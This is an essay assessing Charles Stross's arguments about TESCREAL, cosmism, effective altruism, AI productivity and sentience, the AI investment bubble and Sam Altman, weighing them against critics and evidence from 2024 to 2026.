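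After the Stuttgart talk, a commenter on LessWrong made the objection more strongly. The commenter called it an "outright weird claim" that cosmism played a part in American transhumanism in the 1990s, and knew of no evidence for it. The commenter saw cosmism as a case of parallel evolution, with people in Orthodox Russia and California arriving at similar ideas separately. The commenter also pointed out that many science fiction ideas came from working scientists, such as the physicist Freeman Dyson and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who were trying to find out what is physically possible.

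Cosmism's obscurity makes the commenter's view more likely. According to an essay in e-flux, cosmism could not gain a broad international presence for a long time, partly because Fyodorov was a modest, private man devoted to his work as a librarian. An American writer in 1940 could easily have imagined immortality and star travel without having heard of him.

Other writers think the influence was real. In a scholarly chapter on what he calls "dark cosmism", Genovese argues that Fyodorov's ideas "motivate much of our techno-capitalist present" (Genovese). The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff traces the influence through Track Two diplomacy, a series of unofficial discussions that the United States and the Soviet Union began in the 1980s, where Russian scientists and spiritualists met Americans. According to his *The Russians aren’t coming to Silicon Valley, they’re already here*, Silicon Valley's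 technologists came into direct contact there with the cosmists' intellectual descendants.

Meetings are better evidence of influence than resemblance is, but they don't prove it. American science fiction was full of space colonies and immortals long before the 1980s, so Rushkoff would need to find someone who came home with an idea they hadn't had before. Stross also traces the influence through science fiction instead of the diplomacy Rushkoff describes. The best candidate for Stross's link is probably Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian rocket pioneer, who studied as a young man in the library where Fyodorov worked. But engineers abroad could use Tsiolkovsky's equations without adopting his teacher's plan to raise the dead.

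Fyodorov's plan is also a poor fit as a source for this religion. The Latecomer's *Uncommon Tasks*, which compares cosmism with longtermism, notes that Fyodorov thought the living had a duty to resurrect the dead. Longtermists worry about people who don't exist yet and rarely mention a debt to their ancestors. Fyodorov also wanted immortality for everyone, which doesn't suit a religion for the rich. The evidence so far shows a strong resemblance but doesn't prove influence. Stross's argument would be better if he dropped cosmism and kept Christianity as the source.

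### One ideology or several

James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, reject the whole acronym. Their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" calls it a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. They are not defending billionaires, and when they returned to the question on Bungacast's podcast *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), they also discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what might replace it.

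"Conspiracy theory" seems too strong a term for putting people in a loose and unflattering category. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that cosmism was a stretch, but answered that the other movements obviously overlap and that nearly every label in the acronym would fit both Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Cosmism remains a weak spot, though. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, even though the acronym implies he is great friends with them.

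The acronym is harder to defend when it covers both Yudkowsky and Andreessen. Yudkowsky thinks that AGI, if anyone builds it with today's understanding, will wipe out humanity, so he wants to pause AI research indefinitely. Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and wants nobody to slow it down. If TESCREAL is one ideology, its believers disagree about whether to build advanced AI or ban it.

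Torres answers this in Truthdig by tracing AI's boosters and its doomers to common origins in the TESCREAL bundle. In a line that DAIR quotes, Torres also compares effective altruists with effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and concludes that "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical". Both groups expect a future of superhuman machines and settled galaxies, but they disagree about how to reach it safely.

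Brennan partly agrees. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats arguing would notice how much they had in common, such as a belief in elections and in the right to criticise leaders. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will get strange soon and that our descendants should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all, when someone can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or leave the Earth.

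Gebru and Torres allow for some of this in the passage Jaiswal quotes, writing that TESCREAL drives the race for AGI "even though not everyone associated with the goal" shares its worldview. Torres also knows the movements well as a former longtermist. Even earlier, Torres had criticised transhumanism, and told Sirius in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* that this critique was the second paper Torres ever published. Torres has been less patient with the charge of bias. When the philosopher Seth Lazar called the term "highly polemical" and said it ignored other strands in the history of AI, Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

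The disagreement weakens the claim that TESCREAL is a religion *for the rich* more than it weakens Stross's comparison with religion. Religions often split, and Catholics and Protestants fought wars for more than a century despite sharing a Bible and a belief in heaven. But an indefinite pause on AI research would cost the men on Stross's list a great deal of money, and Yudkowsky argues for one from beliefs that are part of TESCREAL. Gebru and Torres can argue that companies use talk of safety as cover, and some may, but that doesn't explain why other people want those companies to stop.

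### Effective altruism and present-day suffering

In Scientific American, Stross accuses effective altruists and longtermists of giving too little weight to people suffering today in order to bring about a better future centuries away. This misdescribes effective altruism. Brennan explains that large funders in the movement, such as Open Philanthropy, keep a "portfolio", giving some money to charities that mainly help people alive today and some to charities that mainly help future people. They do this because the best opportunities in any one area run out. Some individuals also divide their efforts, working to prevent engineered pandemics while giving a fifth of their salary for malaria nets. Stross could reasonably argue that the portfolio leans too far towards the future, but that would be a complaint about how the money is divided.

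His criticism of longtermism is stronger. Torres points out that, for a longtermist, the worst thing about an AI catastrophe would be the trillions of people who would never be born, rather than the eight billion who would die. Someone could easily use that to excuse neglecting the living. Brennan replies that people who worry about an AI catastrophe mostly expect it within decades, so they are worried about people alive now, including themselves. If so, their disagreement with Torres is mostly about the facts. If AI might kill everyone in thirty years, it deserves attention on any ordinary view of ethics.

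Stross said in the talk that longtermists discount the harm of climate change. Brennan argues that longtermism gives people *more* reason to care about it. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand, which is a huge risk to someone who cares about all future generations, perhaps big enough to justify banning aeroplanes for a while. But as Brennan admits, longtermists don't campaign for such a ban, because they think other dangers are worse. So Stross is right that they rank climate change lower than he would, but probably wrong that they do it because they care less about the harm.

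### Religion and truth

In his 2011 post, Stross asked whether transhumanism's root in Russian Orthodox Christianity should "affect our evaluation of its validity", and left his readers to decide. It should affect it little, if at all. In a comment on The New Atlantis's reply, a reader signing as J. Hughes remarked that Russian religious ideas seemed to have inspired parts of transfinite mathematics as well. Mathematicians judge that work by whether its proofs are valid, regardless of its authors' religious beliefs.

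The method can also be used against anyone's beliefs. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the way Gebru and Torres talk about millenarianism to theological arguments of the early and mid-twentieth century. If a religious origin were enough to refute a belief, it would count against the critics' beliefs too.

The comparison is better evidence about the believers. People would like to live forever, so they are likely to accept weak arguments that they can, and a community that treats doubters as heretics will miss some good objections. That is a reason to check its claims carefully, though it would be a stronger one if Stross used the word "religion" more sparingly. In November 2025, Stross suggested on his blog that nation-states are also products of secular religions, with the American constitution as holy scripture and the pledge of allegiance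 as a daily prayer. If patriotism is a religion, a great many people belong to one, so it is less damning to say that Musk does.

TESCREAL's promises also differ from Christianity's because they are about machines, so people can find out whether at least some of them are true. Epstein recalls that his teacher Sherwin Wine, an atheist rabbi, liked to say he had always denied there was a God but "never said there wouldn't be one in the future". Whether anybody can copy a mind into a computer is a question for neuroscientists and engineers. Stross addressed this kind of question in his 2011 essay against the Singularity, and his arguments there could be right or wrong whether or not TESCREAL is a religion.

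## Stross on AI, Altman and the wealth behind it since 2024

In his 2023 Scientific American article, Stross traced tech billionaires' interest in Mars colonies to Gernsback and Fyodorov. He has since written less about billionaires' reading and more about their assets, in posts on share prices, power stations and software budgets.

The change had begun by April 2024, when he published a blog post called *The Radiant Future! (Of 1995)*. The post imagines an internet bubble that delivered on its promises, but readers on cctalk, a mailing list about old computers, argued over one sentence, in which Stross described the AI boom as "clearly being pumped up by fascist-adjacent straight white males" who wanted to protect their own wealth and privilege. One subscriber, Sellam Abraham, stopped reading there and attributed the sentence to a hormonal problem. Rola (2024), who had recommended the post,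 didn't endorse the sentence but was willing to believe that people could misuse any good invention. The sentence is as much abuse as argument, but it contains the claim Stross has developed since, that the AI boom protects fortunes people already have.

### AI as a prop for old money

Stross explained how this might work in "Interim update", posted on 23 September 2025. He thinks the very rich are running out of safe places to put their money. Computer chips used to improve so quickly that technology was a reliable investment, but that improvement has almost stopped. Solar power has become so cheap that the owners of coal and oil reserves may never sell them.

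In his view, AI data centres help with both problems. They hold up the value of Nvidia, which makes the chips, and of OpenAI and Anthropic, which he thought had no clear path to profit. They create demand for commercial property after the pandemic emptied offices, and they use so much electricity that old fossil fuel plants keep running.

The point about electricity holds whether or not the models are any good, because a data centre burns the same amount of gas either way. The point about property is weaker, because developers mostly construct new buildings for large data centres near a power supply, which doesn't help the owners of empty office towers in city centres. Stross also writes in the same post of "a vast international far-right conspiracy", but landlords, oil companies and chip investors could all want data centres without conspiring.

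"The pivot", from 17 October 2025, is mostly about energy. Stross calls 2025 the pivotal year of our times, as 1968 was for the postwar world, because the fossil fuel economy is ending and its owners can't imagine keeping their position without it. He gives AI only a few lines, comparing the data centres to "2020's Bored Ape NFTs", digital certificates for cartoon apes that briefly sold for very high prices. He expects that LLMs, so far as they are useful at all, will end up running on people's own machines. Science fiction remains mainly in a joke about living in the backstory of a 1970s novel where billionaires flee to space and leave everyone else to the disasters John W. Campbell allotted them.

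Stross is careless with some facts here. He writes that China met a 2030 goal for net-zero emissions in 2024, but that goal was for wind and solar capacity, and China's net-zero date is 2060. He also says that Thiel "apparently believes Greta Thunberg is the AntiChrist". The Economist's *The Antichrist* (2025) reports a slightly milder view, in which the climate activist is one of the Antichrist's footsoldiers.

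### Barnum's Law and the programmers

In "Barnum's Law of CEOs", posted on 9 December 2025, Stross asks why so many companies order their staff to use AI. He cites a survey of about 7,000 professionals in six countries, commissioned by the software company Dayforce. It found that 87% of executives used AI at work, compared with 57% of managers and 27% of other employees.

Stross attributes the gap to the work executives do. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, described a chief executive as a tie-breaker. The people closest to the work should make most decisions, so only disputes that nobody below can settle reach the top. A chief executive therefore spends a lot of time judging arguments, and LLMs are very good at producing text that sounds like an argument. The executive is impressed, assumes the tool is just as useful to everyone else, and concludes that anyone who avoids it is lazy. This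 suits the AI companies, because the same executive approves big purchases.

Stross presents this as speculation. *Links February 2026* (2026) calls it a good theory and concludes that companies should replace their chief executives with LLMs. Doctorow (2026), in *Why businesses lie about AI*, adds that the public makes a similar mistake, believing rich executives about AI because it assumes that rich people must be clever. But the survey results may simply reflect that executives write a lot of memos and that nobody can tell them not to use a chatbot.

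Stross's own evidence also weakens the theory. He says that "we know that LLMs reduce programmer productivity" and quotes a 2025 trial by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 real tasks from open-source projects they already knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. If programmers can misjudge how AI affects their own work, Stross doesn't need a special weakness in chief executives to explain the enthusiasm for it.

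The trial was good, but it tested the tools of early 2025 on projects whose developers had little to learn from a machine. Newer evidence contradicts the general claim that LLMs slow programmers down. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. This measures models working alone, so it isn't a repeat of the trial, but tools that good seem unlikely to still slow programmers down by a fifth.

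*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Stross makes fun of this kind of order, but it worked. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later had to undo didn't rise. That result calls for a little caution, because people told to double a number can often do so without getting more done.

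Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) cites Christian Catalini's explanation that AI has made things much easier to generate but no easier to check. Stross was therefore wrong about the programmers, at least by 2026, but he may still be right that their bosses expect too much.

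Stross himself seems to have softened on this. In February 2026 he shared an article on Mastodon about how LLMs flatten prose into blandness. A reader suggested that the same averaging might explain why AI seems more effective for code, where people usually want a conventional solution. Stross agreed, and added that programming languages express a narrower range of meaning than human ones, so there is less that is unique to lose.

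### Intelligence and sentience

Stross wrote in the "Barnum's Law" post that "today's LLMs are not intelligent". In his account, an LLM is "autocomplete on steroids" because it produces something shaped like an answer rather than answering the question.

Events in 2026 contradicted this. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

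The checker would have rejected something that only looked like a proof, even if it might have fooled a chief executive. If intelligence means the ability to solve hard, unsolved problems, LLMs now have some. Stross could answer that he means something else, such as understanding what the symbols refer to, but then nobody could use his claim to predict what the machines will be able to do.

Stross posted "On the non-use of AI in my writing process" around the beginning of August 2026. In an extract in *August 2026 AI links* (2026), he writes that he sees "no reason to credit LLMs with sentience". They have no bodies, and he thinks they have no way to connect the words they handle with things in the world. He argues that people see a mind in them anyway because our ancestors evolved to look for causes with intentions. Someone who finds lion droppings and no gazelles should assume there are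 lions about, and people who read a fluent sentence similarly assume that somebody meant it. Joseph Weizenbaum noticed this in the 1960s with ELIZA, his very simple chatbot.

This explains well why people would believe in a mind even if there were none. It doesn't show that there is none, since the gazelles do sometimes leave because of a lion. *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness*, a reply to another science fiction writer with similar views, imagines a complete simulation of a human brain used to produce text one word at a time. Its output would look like autocomplete, but that would be a poor reason to deny that it was conscious. Consciousness depends on the underlying process, and researchers disagree about which processes produce experience. The Riemann proof doesn't help either, because a machine might prove theorems without feeling anything. Stross's view on sentience is reasonable,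 but the question is open.

### Refusing to use it

Most of the August post gives Stross's reasons for not using AI in his own work. *Скальци и Джордж Мартин объявили войну Майкрософт и Гугл* (Antipov, 2026) summarised them for a Russian news site. Stross writes fiction because he likes the process and sees no point in handing it to a machine. He also objects to the source of the training data. He is one of the authors covered by a $1.5 billion settlement with Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of pirated books, and he compares the industry's business to selling people their own stolen property. Bots that collect text for AI companies sometimes overload the old server his blog runs on. He worries that if he gave a chatbot the outline of a novel, a later model might offer the plot to somebody else.

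Stross would accept a model that ran entirely on his own computer and worked like a spell checker. It could draw up a timeline of a manuscript's scenes and map where each character's name appears. So he objects mainly to the companies and to machines doing the writing, and much less to the software.

The writer Tim Boucher thinks refusals like this are a waste. He was responding to an earlier remark by Stross, who said he wouldn't open a ChatGPT account because somebody would eventually hack the user database, and because being seen to use it was "potential career poison" for a novelist. Boucher respects Stross but calls this attitude stupid. He writes that an "alien intelligence" has landed on Earth and the people best suited to understand it are refusing to look. If creative and warm-hearted people stay away, he argues, people with doctorates in mathematics will decide how it develops.

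Stross's fear for his career was sensible. Scalzi (2026) describes a much-discussed first novel that was withdrawn from publishers and film companies over suspicions that its author had used AI. The buyers weren't sure they could register the copyright. Stross is safer than a beginner, since he could point to decades of books written before ChatGPT, but he'd gain little from the risk.

Boucher is partly right, however, because Stross's least reliable claims are about what LLMs can do, and his main evidence for them was a trial of tools that soon went out of date. Someone who used the systems regularly would probably have noticed that. But using ChatGPT wouldn't have taught him much about who owns the data centres or where the training data came from, which is what he mostly writes about now.

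### Whether AI is a bubble

Stross predicted in "The pivot" that the coming crash would make those of 2000 and 2008 "look like storms in a teacup". AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. The main index of American chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay.

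The crash Stross described hasn't happened yet. After another bad day on 4 December, the Nasdaq, an index of mostly technology shares, stood at 24,187, up from about 22,700 when he published his warning. Between 2000 and 2002 it lost more than three quarters of its value.

Growing sales at OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't refute him, because a company can sell more every month and still spend more than it earns. *August 2026 AI links* also quotes a December 2025 essay in which Tim O'Reilly and Mike Loukides proposed more useful signs of a bubble. In a bubble, AI companies would keep relying on circular financing, in which they and their suppliers fund one another, their customers' projects would stall at the pilot stage, and investors would eventually demand profits that the companies couldn't deliver. The worries in the autumn suggest that investors have begun to ask for profits, but it isn't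 yet clear whether the companies can deliver them.

Stross's two comparisons also lead to different predictions. In "Interim update" he called AI "dot-com 3.0", and a month later he compared it to NFTs. The internet kept growing after the dot-com crash wiped out investors' fortunes, but hardly anything was left after the NFT market collapsed. The evidence on mathematics and programming makes the NFT comparison look wrong, but the dot-com one may well be right. Stross worked at a dot-com startup, so he ought to know that an important technology can still ruin its investors.

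### Who controls it

Stross's claim that AI concentrates power is, if anything, stronger if LLMs are capable and worth their price. A few rich men who owned a useless technology would have only their money and the influence it buys, and would lose much of both in a crash. If they own machines that can do the work of programmers and mathematicians, they have a kind of power that earlier rich men lacked. So the evidence against Stross's claims about intelligence and productivity makes his claim about power more worrying.

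Other people have reached the same conclusion without sharing Stross's low opinion of LLMs. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) worries less about a rogue superintelligence than about cheap AI-powered hacking and a handful of companies using public fear to lock everyone else out of the technology. He opens by quoting, as a warning, a line from Frank Herbert's *Dune* about people who handed their thinking to machines, which let other men with machines enslave them.

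It is uncertain how far the concentration will go. The leading American companies do not let people download their strongest models, but anyone can download Chinese models that are only some months behind. If Stross is right that useful LLMs will move onto people's own computers, the owners of the data centres will have less control than he fears.

### Altman as believer or conman

In "The pivot", Stross argues that the ultra-rich aren't very bright because swindlers rob them so easily. His examples of swindlers are Bernie Madoff, Sam Bankman-Fried "and arguably Sam Altman", who runs OpenAI and wasn't among the five billionaires Stross named in 2023. Madoff and Bankman-Fried were convicted of fraud. Altman hasn't been, so his inclusion depends heavily on the word "arguably". Stross also presents Altman as someone who takes advantage of rich people's beliefs, whereas the men in the 2023 article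 held such beliefs themselves.

Altman's writing fits the older account better. In *The Merge*, a blog post from December 2017, he argued that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants. He thought that digital intelligence might replace us, that our best hope was to merge with it, and that the merger had already begun with our phones. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, five years away from releasing ChatGPT, and he had little to gain from saying this. Naked Capitalism's *Silicon Valley Ideologies as a Lens for Viewing Current Events* (2025) counts him as a TESCREAList and guesses that he wouldn't mind if uploaded minds took over the world. That guess goes too far, since he presented the merger as a way for people to avoid being replaced.

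In July 2026 Altman, who had good reason to talk up AI, told the podcast Relentless, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Musk posted much the same thing that week, and in May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had spoken of "standing in the foothills". They sound like the people in *Ghost Engine*, who believe in a singularity that never came. But Stross's own 2011 forecast that there would be neither a fast nor a slow take-off also looks doubtful, because METR finds that the length of task AI can handle doubles about every 3.6 months.

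Altman could have made his 2026 remark as either a salesman or a believer, but he had little reason to write the 2017 post unless he was a believer. Stross would therefore do better to apply his original theory to Altman than to call him a swindler.
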